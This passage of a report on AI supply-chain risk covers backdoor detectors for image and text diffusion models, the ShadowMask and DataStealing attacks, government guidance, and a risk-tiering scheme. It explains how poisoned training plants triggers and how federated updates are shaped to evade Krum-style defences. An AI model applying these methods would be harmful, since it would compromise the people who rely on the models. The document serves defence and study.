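TNCₜ = average squared difference between the predictions at steps t and t − 1

A sudden rise at certain steps suggests a backdoor. A hosted provider could supply this log without revealing the model's weights, if the customer's contract requires it. The detector also needs about 500 ordinary examples to establish what is normal.

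*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects backdoors using only the prompts and the generated pictures. It uses another AI model to compare the objects in the prompt with those in the picture. If the prompt asks for a dog and the picture shows a cat, the detector changes other parts of the prompt and generates several new pictures. If the cat keeps appearing, it is more likely to come from a backdoor than from an ordinary mistake.

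| Detector | Needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDDL | Weights | Five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97% to 99% of prompts classified correctly |
| NDDL | Weights | Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 91% classified correctly |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Noise log | Five attacks | Average accuracy 11% better than earlier methods |
| *BlackMirror* | Prompts and pictures | Five attack methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in eight variants | Found 95% of triggered prompts; flagged 15% of ordinary ones |

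The drop on Stable Diffusion 3.5 matters because that version uses a newer type of denoiser. On the Rickrolling attack, NDDL's error rate rose from 1.8% on version 1.5 to 8.8% on version 3.5. The older detectors did worse on version 3.5, and one, UFID, classified only 42% of prompts correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, are therefore an optimistic guide to how well detectors work on current models.

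BlackMirror's false alarms would be a practical problem, because a team that made 200 pictures a week would have to investigate about 30 of them needlessly. The paper's text gives a false-positive rate below 5% for attacks that replace one object with another, but its results show 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit. The rate was 28% for an attack that always produces the same picture. BlackMirror is still a clear improvement on UFID, which also works without access to the model but flagged 49% of ordinary prompts on average.

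All three detectors examine prompts as they arrive, so they cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses its trigger. A week of clean results would show only that no prompt had contained a detectable trigger. The NDDL and BlackMirror tests did not include a poisoned ControlNet or a hijacked random-number source, and a backdoor in either could leave different traces.

Once a detector finds a backdoor, an organisation that has the model's weights may be able to repair it. The method in *Backdoor Sentinel* retrains the model only at the steps where the anomaly appeared. It stopped the backdoor in 98.5% of triggered examples on average, with a slight loss of picture quality. For a free adapter or ControlNet, deleting the file and choosing another would usually be easier.

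### Diffusion models that write text

Most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks, called masks, and fills in several at each step. It learns by restoring text in which the training software has masked some tokens.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* as the first systematic study of backdoors planted in these models during training. Their attack, ShadowMask, changes how the training software hides text. In poisoned examples, the software replaces some tokens with the trigger instead of a mask. The model still learns to fill in masks, but also learns to turn the trigger into the attacker's text.

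The attack succeeded almost every time on a small model with 139 million parameters when the team poisoned 0.1% of its training data. When the team instead fine-tuned part of a clean model, it had to poison 1% of the data. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a larger model that answers questions, the attack succeeded every time, and the share of ordinary answers that another AI model rated as good fell only from 85% to 82%. Rewording the users' questions lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 95%, and the share of good answers fell from 83% to 66%.

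ShadowMask requires control of the training process. Cao and colleagues also tried ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker can only add examples, and found it much less reliable. At a 1% poisoning rate, it succeeded 2% of the time when the attacker's text was one token long and 53% of the time when it was 36 tokens long. They call ordinary poisoning ineffective on these models, which is too strong given the 53% success rate. Still, the comparison suggests that the publisher of a diffusion language model is a greater concern than a stranger who posts poisoned web pages.

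Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, later published a defence called UNMASK. It gives each word in the prompt a score:

suspicion = influence × independence

To measure influence, UNMASK hides the word and checks how much the model's predicted answer changes. To measure independence, it compares two probabilities for the word:

independence = m ÷ (m + c)

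Here c is the probability the model assigns to the word given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability it assigns without any context. If c is 0.30 and m is 0.01, the word fits its context well and scores 0.03. If c is 0.001 and m is 0.01, the word looks out of place and scores 0.91. A trigger tends to score highly on both measures because it controls the answer and doesn't fit the rest of the sentence.

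The team tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, made with ShadowMask and another attack, BadDLM. It detected 99.3% of triggered prompts when the researchers set it to flag 5% of ordinary ones. The best method adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8%. Once UNMASK had found a trigger, further training taught the model to answer as though the trigger were absent. This cut the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1% and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers.

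These are strong results, but several researchers worked on both ShadowMask and UNMASK, and only two attacks were available for the test. The team also considered an attacker who tries to evade the detector by training the backdoor to have less influence on the first prediction, but this reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. Like Microsoft's scanner, UNMASK needs the model's weights.

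### Whether diffusion models are easier to poison

An organisation might want to give every diffusion model a higher risk score than other types. The experiments do not support this. They used different amounts of poison, different goals and attackers with different access:

| Model and attacker's goal | What the attacker controlled | Amount of poison | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: answer in German | Fine-tuning data | 50 to 90 examples | Over 80% |
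| ControlNet: draw an explicit picture | Training data | 10 of 1,000 images | 64% to 98% |
| Image diffusion model (TooBad): draw a chosen picture | Data and training process | 0.5% | Over 85% |
| Diffusion language model: write a chosen text | Training data | 1% | 2% for the shortest text, 53% for the longest |
| Diffusion language model (ShadowMask): write a chosen text | Data and training process | 0.1% | Nearly 100% |

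None of these experiments made a fair comparison, which would give the same attacker the same access and an equivalent goal on both types of model. The two tests on diffusion language models come closest to a controlled comparison, but they differ in the attacker's access rather than the type of model.

Another reason the insurer's image generator is more exposed than many language models is that the team built it from several publishers' files. A team using a hosted image generator would avoid most of those files, even though the provider's model might also use diffusion. A language model with three downloaded adapters would have the same problem. It makes more sense to count a model's outside parts than to add points because it uses diffusion.

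### Marketing pictures and synthetic scans

The consequence of a poisoned image generator depends on how its pictures are used. If the insurer's marketing team asks for a family in front of a house and gets an explicit image, an employee will delete it and try again. A subtle change, such as a competitor's logo in the background, might reach the website and embarrass the company. The harm is limited as long as a person looks at each picture before publication. Malicious code in one of the files is a more serious risk because it can affect the server whatever the pictures show.

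A hospital could use the same technology with much worse consequences. Suppose it has too few scans of a rare disease to train a diagnostic classifier, so it generates artificial ones. In this invented example, someone has added a small mark to 1% of the 20,000 real scans used to train the generator and labelled them as healthy. The generator amplifies the mark to 3%, and the hospital produces 100,000 artificial scans:

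Marked scans in the real data: 20,000 × 1% = 200

Marked scans in the artificial data: 100,000 × 3% = 3,000

A radiologist is unlikely to examine all 100,000 scans. If the marked scans show disease but are labelled "healthy", a classifier trained on them may learn to miss the disease whenever the mark appears. The harm would then occur in a different model from the one the attacker poisoned, and people investigating the classifier might never trace the fault to the generator.

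This outcome is not certain. Pan and colleagues found that generators trained on lightly poisoned data can help developers build classifiers that resist this kind of attack. But the hospital can't assume its generator will have that effect. It should inspect the real scans before training, look for repeated marks in a sample of the artificial scans, and test the classifier on real scans that weren't used to train either model. That last test would probably miss a backdoor if the real scans lacked the mark, so the first two checks are still necessary.

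### Stealing private images through a shared generator

Several hospitals might train such a generator together through federated learning because none has enough scans alone. *DataStealing* (Gan, Miao and Yang, 2024) shows how someone at one hospital could use a backdoor to take private images out of the hospital. Security rules may stop this person from copying files to a USB drive or sending them over the internet. But the training software still sends model updates to the central server, and the person can alter the training.

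The attacker trains the hospital's copy of the model to reproduce a particular private image whenever the starting noise contains a chosen pattern. Federated averaging carries the backdoor into the shared model. After the consortium releases that model, an accomplice elsewhere downloads it, enters the pattern and gets the image.

One trigger yields one image, so the attacker needs thousands of triggers. Gan and colleagues make them from a grid of 225 possible points. The number of different pairs is

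225 × 224 ÷ 2 = 25,200

With three points per trigger, there would be about 1.9 million combinations, slightly fewer than the 2 million that the paper claims.

Planting so many backdoors is harder than planting one. Poisoned data alone did not work well, so the attacker also had to enlarge the hospital's update to keep averaging from diluting it. This attack worked against plain federated averaging and extracted thousands of images. Defences such as Krum, which reject updates too different from the rest, could stop it.

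Gan and colleagues then designed an attack to get past such defences. It changes only the weights that matter most to the picture, so the update looks more like the others. It also enlarges one unimportant weight by a known amount. When the next version of the shared model arrives, the attacker checks how much of that change remains to learn whether the server accepted the update, then adjusts the size of the next one. They report that this method defeated advanced distance-based defences.

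The experiments used small photographs, celebrity faces and pictures of bedrooms, so they do not show how well the attack would work on medical scans. In the experiments, the attacker also knows how many clients are taking part and can change the training software freely. Both assumptions are realistic for an employee who runs the training server in a consortium of five hospitals.

A consortium can make this harder by requiring a second person at each hospital to approve changes to the training software. It can also keep the finished generator on its own server and let outsiders request pictures without choosing the starting noise. Outsiders would then have no way to enter the attacker's patterns, but researchers who need the model's weights would lose access to them.

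## The eight-agency guidance of March 2026 and the rules around it

Governments have written advice on many of these risks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its AI supply chain guidance on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. The current version also carries the names of agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

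The same text has been published in several editions. The US National Security Agency posted it as an information sheet, TechInformed reported. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, is another edition and includes a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice. These editions are not independent sources of advice.

### Six components and ten risks

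The agencies divide the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. They describe ten risks and attach a question to each, which a buyer can also put to a vendor. In shortened form:

| Component | Risk | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor or biased data | Where does the training data come from, and how do you ensure its quality? |
| Data | Data poisoning | How do you ensure that nobody has tampered with it? |
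| Data | Exposure of training data | How do you limit the damage if someone extracts it? |
| Models | Malicious code in a saved model | How do you verify the file? |
| Models | Model poisoning | How do you ensure that nobody has maliciously changed the model? |
| Models | Malware hidden among the weights | How do you ensure that the model contains none? |
| Models | Inputs designed to fool the model | How do you make it resilient to unusual inputs? |
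| Software | Unsafe libraries and tools | How do you keep them from adding weaknesses? |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Weak points in devices, drivers and networks | How do you leave attackers fewer ways in? |
| Third-party services | A supplier's poor security | How do you avoid being harmed by it? |

For data, the agencies put prevention ahead of detection. They advise organisations to hold outside data on an isolated system, test it there and move it only after it passes. The insurer could do this with a contractor's training examples. The agencies also prefer real data to generated data because generation can introduce bias. The hospital's synthetic scans suggest another reason, since the generator amplified a planted mark.

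For models, the agencies recommend file formats that cannot run code and a registry of versions that staff have tested and approved. Staff should repeat the tests while a model is in use and monitor its inputs and outputs. They also have to protect the reference data they compare results with, because poisoned reference data would make the comparison unreliable.

The agencies want organisations to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which lists the models, datasets and software in an AI system and their origins. They also describe reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions so that the customer can build the model and compare checksums. This might suit a small fraud detector, but reproducing a large language model would mean repeating its training, which few customers could afford.

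The guidance is not cautious enough about pruning, compression and fine-tuning. It lists them as effective ways to disrupt something hidden in a model, often with some loss of performance. But the strongest backdoor in the agent experiment survived clean fine-tuning, and an attacker can design a model that becomes harmful only after quantisation, a common form of compression.

The agencies' advice on software is closer to ordinary security practice. They recommend verifying, scanning and testing packages, installing security updates, and giving each program only the permissions it needs. They give the example of an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024 so that installing it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. For hardware, they recommend signed drivers and firmware, checks on the software that starts the computer, and a separate network for administrators.

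For third-party services, most of the protection comes from the contract. The agencies suggest audit rights and incident reporting, as they do for fine-tuning contractors. They also suggest limiting the vendor's use of the customer's data for training. The organisation also needs its own incident response plan.

### The limits of hashes and comparisons

The agencies acknowledge that a hash can only verify data against its source, and the same limit applies to a model's hash. Methods for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development, so a buyer cannot yet expect a complete history from most vendors.

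The agencies also accept that ensemble methods may be impractical for lower-risk uses, because they are complex and take more resources. These methods train several models on different data for the same task and compare the results. The insurer could train three fraud detectors on records from different sources and investigate claims where one disagreed with the other two. The comparison would reveal little if all three had learned from the same poisoned source.

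The agencies also mention scanners and other security tools, but warn that the tools' effectiveness can be hard to verify. They leave it to each organisation to judge a tool before relying on it.

### No ranking, and two gaps

The guidance lists eight kinds of measure for data and eleven for models, with some overlap, and does not rank them. The agencies tell organisations to set priorities through their own risk assessment. They comment briefly on effort, saying that safe file formats rarely have significant drawbacks and that avoiding unknown sources is simple, but these comments do not help an organisation decide which of its models to examine first.

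The agencies advise prioritising suppliers and components that perform critical cyber security functions. If the insurer followed only that advice, it would examine its malware detector before a model that approves payments without a human check, even though a compromise of the payment model might well have more serious consequences.

The guidance covers a model's source better than it covers the other three facts that help to judge likelihood. On fine-tuning, the agencies ask organisations to consider who has access to data and models, and note that testing is especially important for fine-tuned models. They give no procedure for checking an adapter together with its base model.

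The agencies mention neither federated learning nor diffusion models. Their general advice on files and libraries still applies to the insurer's image generator, but five hospitals training a shared model would find nothing on how to limit a hostile participant's updates. The agencies refer readers to more specific advice for large language models and agents.

Plexal and GCSCC call federated training a "grey zone" because monitoring designed for one organisation's network does not suit training spread across many devices. They recommend AIBOMs, continuous monitoring and cryptographic authenticity checks against model poisoning, including in federated training. A cryptographic signature could confirm that an update came from a particular hospital, but not that the update was harmless.

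### How much organisations can see

The eight agencies say that effective risk management requires full visibility of AI systems and their supply chain. Many organisations may be far from that, as 78% of participants in the March 2026 white paper from Plexal and GCSCC had only limited or partial visibility.

That figure appears to come from the survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, since 14 of 18 is 77.8%. The workshop, in September 2025, had 17 participants from 10 organisations, and no share of 17 people rounds to 78%. Even for a random sample of 18, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 91%.

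The sample was not random, and some respondents shared an employer. It included people from Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems, Lloyds Banking Group and government. People who attend a workshop on AI security may know their suppliers better than most, or may be quicker to notice what they don't know. The survey is evidence that poor visibility occurs even among organisations with an interest in the subject, but it cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

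### More specific guidance from NIST

An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it after an executive order required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Documents NIST had already issued keep their old titles.

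The most detailed text so far is an outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. It covers predictive models for two business uses, forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. In both, the organisation updates the model with later results, so someone who can falsify those results could influence the model.

NIST plans to label each control in the finished overlay with the attacks it addresses, using the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. An organisation could then look up a threat such as data poisoning and find specific controls for it, whereas the eight-agency guidance links threats to controls only in broad terms. The control on least privilege, for instance, limits the permissions of models and data pipelines as well as people. NIST also proposes controls on provenance and on the authenticity of components.

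The overlays assume that an organisation already has a security programme and has applied NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems, but a small company may have done neither. NIST intended to publish the first two volumes as drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to complete the series in 2027. In late October 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on the project's page.

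NIST's other project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a ranking. It proposes a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 for each security outcome. For protecting AI systems, it gives a 1 to including supply-chain risk in the organisation's wider risk management, a 2 to setting up a supply-chain programme, and a 3 to agreeing roles with suppliers. It also recommends that organisations give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware.

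Megas and colleagues describe a poisoning attack that needs no direct access to training data. An intruder repeatedly sets off a network alarm while the network keeps working normally. If the detection model learns from each day's activity, it may learn to treat these alarms as false and stop reporting them. Megas and colleagues suggest turning off this continuous learning or validating the data first.

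The proposed priorities apply to security tasks, so the insurer cannot use them to judge whether its claims model is riskier than its image generator. They are also provisional. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as reviewing comments and lists no such draft.

### ETSI, ATLAS and OWASP

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in April 2025. Their 13 principles cover every stage from design to disposal, so they are more useful as a checklist for a whole project than for comparing finished models.

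The US non-profit MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI. Each technique has a code, such as AML.T0020 for poisoning training data and AML.T0058 for publishing a poisoned model. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on large language models. In the 2025 edition, LLM03 covers the supply chain and LLM04 covers data and model poisoning.

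These codes help teams and suppliers describe a problem in the same way, but they do not measure its likelihood or consequence, and they can mislead. Plexal and GCSCC file a compromised programming interface under an older OWASP entry called "Model Poisoning", although they explain that the weakness is not in the model or its data. An organisation that counted incidents by code could mistake an interface problem for a poisoned model.

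Neither the eight-agency guidance nor any of these documents binds a private company by itself. US federal agencies generally have to apply SP 800-53 controls to their systems, but the AI overlays are optional. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find relevant. A customer can make any of the documents binding on a vendor by writing that document's requirements into a contract. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that Congress has told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. Suppliers to the US military may therefore face firmer demands.

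### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Article 15 covers only the systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and model poisoning. The article defines model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, a narrower definition than NIST's.

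The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under their own name. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer, which must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A deployer can become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

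For the insurer, the answer depends on what the model is used for. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk, but not drafting replies to letters. If the insurer built its own life insurance pricing model from an open-weight base, it would be the provider and responsible for measures against poisoning, even though it could not inspect the data the base was trained on. If it bought a finished pricing system and used it unchanged, the vendor would be responsible instead.

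These duties have not yet begun to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment or life insurance pricing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
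| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 does not set a test that models must pass or specify which measures are appropriate. It also does not mention federated training or diffusion models. A hospital consortium that sold a diagnostic system built with federated training would therefore have to decide how to guard against a hostile member's updates, and be ready to justify that choice to a regulator.

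## Ranking deployments by risk: the cases compared and six deployments scored

An organisation has to decide for itself which of its models to examine first, because neither the guidance nor the law sets an order. It can work from the incidents and experiments, which show who could have altered a model and whether anyone was likely to notice.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who needed write access | How much they altered | Real or experimental | Would a check before use have found it? |
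|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF files from Mir2k and timdedid | Holder of a hub account | The chat template; in two files, also a program after the weights | Real | Yes, if it covered both the template and surplus data |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Holder of a hub account | An added script | Real | Yes: the account was not OpenAI's |
| LiteLLM | Someone able to change the genuine package | The package's code | Real | Not by checking the publisher |
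| Gibberish backdoor from web data | Anyone whose text enters the training data | 250 documents | Experiment | Unlikely: the buyer never sees the data |
| Agent backdoor from web data | Anyone whose text enters the training data | About 500,000 short documents | Experiment | Unlikely: ordinary tests looked normal |
| BadBone image models | Publisher of the base model | The weights, through extra training | Experiment | A hash would expose an altered copy; two of three scanners missed every backdoor |
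| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Anyone who can add examples | 25 to 100 of 5,000 examples | Experiment | Sometimes: OpenAI's checks blocked 12 of 24 runs |
| Federated backdoors | 10% of the clients | Those clients' updates | Experiment | Not by a buyer; each of the coordinator's defences stopped some attacks |
| Poisoned ControlNet | Anyone who can add training images | 10 of 1,000 images | Experiment | Unlikely: the user downloads it without the images |

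All the real attacks in the table changed code, scripts or chat templates, and all the experiments changed training data or weights. But a backdoor in the weights is harder to spot than an altered script, so a successful one might never appear in a table like this.

It can also be hard to tell a real attack from a test. Help Net Security reported that the two pickle models ReversingLabs found looked more like a trial of a new method than a finished attack. Yet both opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer, so an organisation that loaded one would have faced much the same risk whatever the model's creator intended.

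Malicious code seems to be more common in older file formats than in GGUF. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a detector called RE-MOAT. Its developers ran it on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious:

23 ÷ 77,974 ≈ 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,400

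Düzgün found about 1 in 45,000 among GGUF repositories. The comparison is rough because one study counted model files and the other repositories. The paper's false-positive rate of 0% means none of the 23 alarms was false. It does not show how many malicious models RE-MOAT missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Hubs can act quickly once somebody reports a problem. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes the discovery of four real malware samples on Hugging Face, including one with a reverse shell. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report, but removal does not protect people who have already downloaded the file.

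### Five questions with three answers each

An organisation can turn these patterns into a short questionnaire. The one below is an illustration that no agency has adopted and nobody has tested against real incidents. Four of its questions help to judge likelihood, and one covers consequence.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: who published the files or runs the model? | The original developer, or the organisation itself | A known third party converted, adapted or supplied part of it | An unknown account, or nobody recorded the publisher |
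| Fine-tuning access: who can add training examples or load an adapter? | Nobody, or a few named staff | A contractor, many staff, or outsiders whose contributions someone limits and reviews | Outsiders, with no limit or review |
| Federated training: did several parties train the model this way? | No | Yes, with many small participants or a coordinator who can inspect each update | Yes, with a few participants in every round whose updates nobody can inspect |
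| Model type: can the organisation scan this kind of model for backdoors? | Yes: a published scanner covers the type, and the organisation has the weights | Partly: it has the weights, but scanners cover only some of the parts | No: no scanner fits, or the organisation lacks the weights |
| Consequence: what can the output do without a human check? | Nothing, because a person checks all of it | Limited harm that staff can reverse | Serious or lasting harm |

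If staff don't know an answer, they should record it as high. This keeps a badly documented deployment from looking safer than a well documented one.

"Low" means low compared with the other answers. The questionnaire leaves out poisoned web data, because nearly every general-purpose model shares that risk.

### From answers to tiers

The formula risk = likelihood × consequence works when both parts are real quantities. A 1% yearly chance of losing £2 million is an expected loss of £20,000 a year. Ratings of low, medium and high only give an order. Nobody has measured whether the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high.

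That matters as soon as someone replaces the words with numbers. Suppose one deployment has medium likelihood and medium consequence, while another has high likelihood and low consequence:

With low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3: the first scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 3 × 1 = 3

With low = 1, medium = 2, high = 5: the first scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 5 × 1 = 5

Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the right order, yet they give different rankings of the deployments. The answers don't show which set is correct. Adding the numbers would have the same problem, and several reassuring answers could also cancel out an alarming one.

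The scheme therefore sorts deployments into three tiers. Staff examine tier 1 first, then tier 2, and leave tier 3 for the next routine review. They find the tier in three steps:

1. If the source is high, put the deployment in tier 1 and stop.
2. Otherwise, take the highest answer on source, fine-tuning access and federated training. This is the deployment's exposure. If exposure is low but model type is high, raise exposure to medium.
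3. Look up the tier:

| Exposure | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Medium | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| High | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |

The first step exists because malicious code in a file can steal passwords no matter how the organisation uses the model's output. It is also based on the strongest available evidence, since all three Hugging Face attacks in 2026 came from the attackers' own accounts.

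Exposure uses the highest answer because an attacker needs only one way in. Careful control of fine-tuning doesn't help if a hostile hospital joins every round of federated training.

Model type has a smaller effect because it gives nobody write access. It affects only the chance of finding a backdoor that someone has already planted.

The borders between tiers are still a matter of judgement. An organisation that disagrees with a border can edit one cell of the table and see which deployments change tier. This is harder to do with a weighted total.

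### Six deployments scored

| Deployment | Source | Fine-tuning access | Federated training | Model type | Consequence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that drafts text | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | 3 |
| The same model as a coding agent | Low | Low | Low | High | High | 1 |
| Re-packaged "uncensored" model | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | 1 |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned on tickets | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | 2 |
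| Diagnostic model from five hospitals | Low | Medium | High | Low | High | 1 |
| Image generator with community adapters | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | 3 |

The insurer's hosted model drafts letters, and a clerk reads each one before it goes out. The insurer cannot scan the weights, so the deployment scores high on model type and its exposure rises to medium. It stays in tier 3 because the consequence is low: a bad draft does no harm until the clerk approves it. If staff have started to send drafts unread, the consequence is no longer low.

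Now suppose the insurer's programmers use the same model as a coding agent with shell access, so it can run commands on their computers. Only the consequence changes. It becomes high because the agent could download and run a stranger's script before anyone saw it, and the deployment moves to tier 1. This is the clearest reason to score each use of a model separately, because an inventory with one line per model would give both uses the same priority.

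The "uncensored" model is a 9-billion-parameter language model that an employee downloaded from an unknown account to try out on an office computer. The employee reads every answer, so the consequence of bad output is low, but the source alone puts the deployment in tier 1.

Most models with this label are probably not malware. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported. All three terms mean that someone has removed a model's safety restrictions. The list in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) shows that at least four of the five malicious models from November had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names:

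4 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600

This rate is only a rough guide, because the two counts come from different months and one uses tags while the other uses names, but it is nearly 30 times the rate Düzgün found among all GGUF repositories. The fake Privacy Filter fits the pattern too. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar malicious script. One account published all six under names borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and one was labelled "uncensored".

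An uncensored model is also harder to check against the original. Its publisher has usually edited the weights, so the hash won't match the developer's file even if the publisher is honest.

The employee can't rely on the hub's clean-up either. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious models, but KIberblick found a copy of one still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file. Staff can use hashes to search their own computers for a file that investigators have already identified, wherever it came from.

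The insurer downloaded the ticket model from its original developer and fine-tuned it on 50,000 customer tickets. Customers wrote much of the training text, but the insurer limits tickets per account and reviews a sample, so fine-tuning access is medium. The model sends routine replies automatically and passes every claim to a clerk. A wrong reply might annoy a customer or give the wrong deadline, but staff can usually fix the problem, so the consequence is also medium, and the deployment goes in tier 2.

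The five hospitals trained their diagnostic model with secure aggregation, so nobody could inspect any individual hospital's updates. Many employees at each hospital could add records. Backdoor scanners for image classifiers exist and the hospitals have the weights, so the deployment scores low on model type. In this example, the model clears some scans as healthy and no radiologist reviews them afterwards. A backdoor could make the model miss a disease, and people might not find out until the patient became ill. High exposure and high consequence put the deployment in tier 1.

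The marketing team's image generator uses a base model from its developer, plus an adapter and a ControlNet from publishers the team has identified. Many staff can load new adapters. The published detectors cover only some of the generator's parts. All three answers are therefore medium. An employee looks at each picture before publication, so the deployment stays in tier 3.

### Changing one answer at a time

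A ranking that depends on one doubtful answer deserves less trust, so it's worth checking how easily each deployment moves. The six deployments allow 36 different changes of one answer by one level. Eleven of them move a deployment to another tier:

| Deployment | Starting tier | Single changes that move it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that drafts text | 3 | Consequence up: tier 2 |
| Coding agent | 1 | Consequence down: tier 2. Model type down: tier 2 |
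| "Uncensored" model | 1 | Source down: tier 3 |
| Model fine-tuned on tickets | 2 | Fine-tuning access up: tier 1; down: tier 3. Consequence up: tier 1; down: tier 3 |
| Diagnostic model | 1 | None |
| Image generator | 3 | Source up: tier 1. Fine-tuning access up: tier 2. Consequence up: tier 2 |

The ticket model's tier changes most easily. The model would move to tier 1 if the insurer stopped limiting and reviewing tickets, and to tier 3 if a clerk read every reply, so staff should take particular care over those two answers.

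Changes in source cause the largest moves between tiers. The "uncensored" model would move from tier 1 to tier 3 if the copy came from a known publisher, and the image generator would move from tier 3 to tier 1 if it used one adapter from an unknown account. These moves are large because of the rule that puts every unknown source in tier 1. Without that rule, the "uncensored" model would go in tier 2, because it has high exposure and low consequence. An organisation that runs untested models only on an isolated computer with no passwords or customer data might reasonably drop the rule for that computer.

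No single change would move the diagnostic model out of tier 1. Letting the coordinator inspect individual updates would reduce the federated answer to medium, but the high consequence would keep the model in tier 1. It would reach tier 2 only if the hospitals also reduced the consequence to medium, perhaps by having a radiologist recheck cleared scans soon enough to correct a mistake. The federated answer did not change the tier of any other deployment either. This doesn't show that federated training is safe, because four of the other five already had medium exposure and the "uncensored" model was in tier 1 because of its source.

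### When consequence outweighs model type

Changing the consequence moved a deployment to a different tier in five of seven tests, whereas changing the model type did so in one. A model's use therefore matters more than its type. For example, the image generator would move from tier 3 to tier 1 if a hospital used the same diffusion model files to produce artificial scans for training a classifier, because the consequence would rise from low to high.

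Under these rules, model type changes the tier only if source, fine-tuning access and federated training are all low and the consequence is medium or high. That is 2 of the 81 possible combinations of the other four answers. By the same count, consequence can change the tier in 54 of 81. These figures describe the rules and are not evidence about attacks, but anyone who wants to give model type more weight can use them to see how large a change that would be.

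Model type mattered in only one case, and that result is the least convincing. If the insurer replaced its hosted coding agent with a downloaded model that it could partly scan, the agent would fall to tier 2. But published scanners miss many backdoors, and an agent with shell access could do just as much damage after a clean scan. An organisation that finds this too generous can put every high-consequence deployment in tier 1. The six deployments would then keep their original ranking.

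### ANSSI's questions without scores

The official document closest to this approach is *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it. It describes five main scenarios: a break-in at the system that hosts the AI, an attack through a supplier, an attack that spreads between connected systems, human or organisational failure, and wrong answers caused by compromised training data.

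ANSSI advises organisations to start with how sensitive the intended use is and to match the system's autonomy to how critical its actions are. This supports giving consequence a large role in the ranking. The self-assessment also covers who has access to the system at each stage of its life, what the system depends on, and whether a malfunction could endanger the organisation. But it doesn't set levels for the answers or a way to combine them, so two departments could answer every question and still disagree about which model to examine first.

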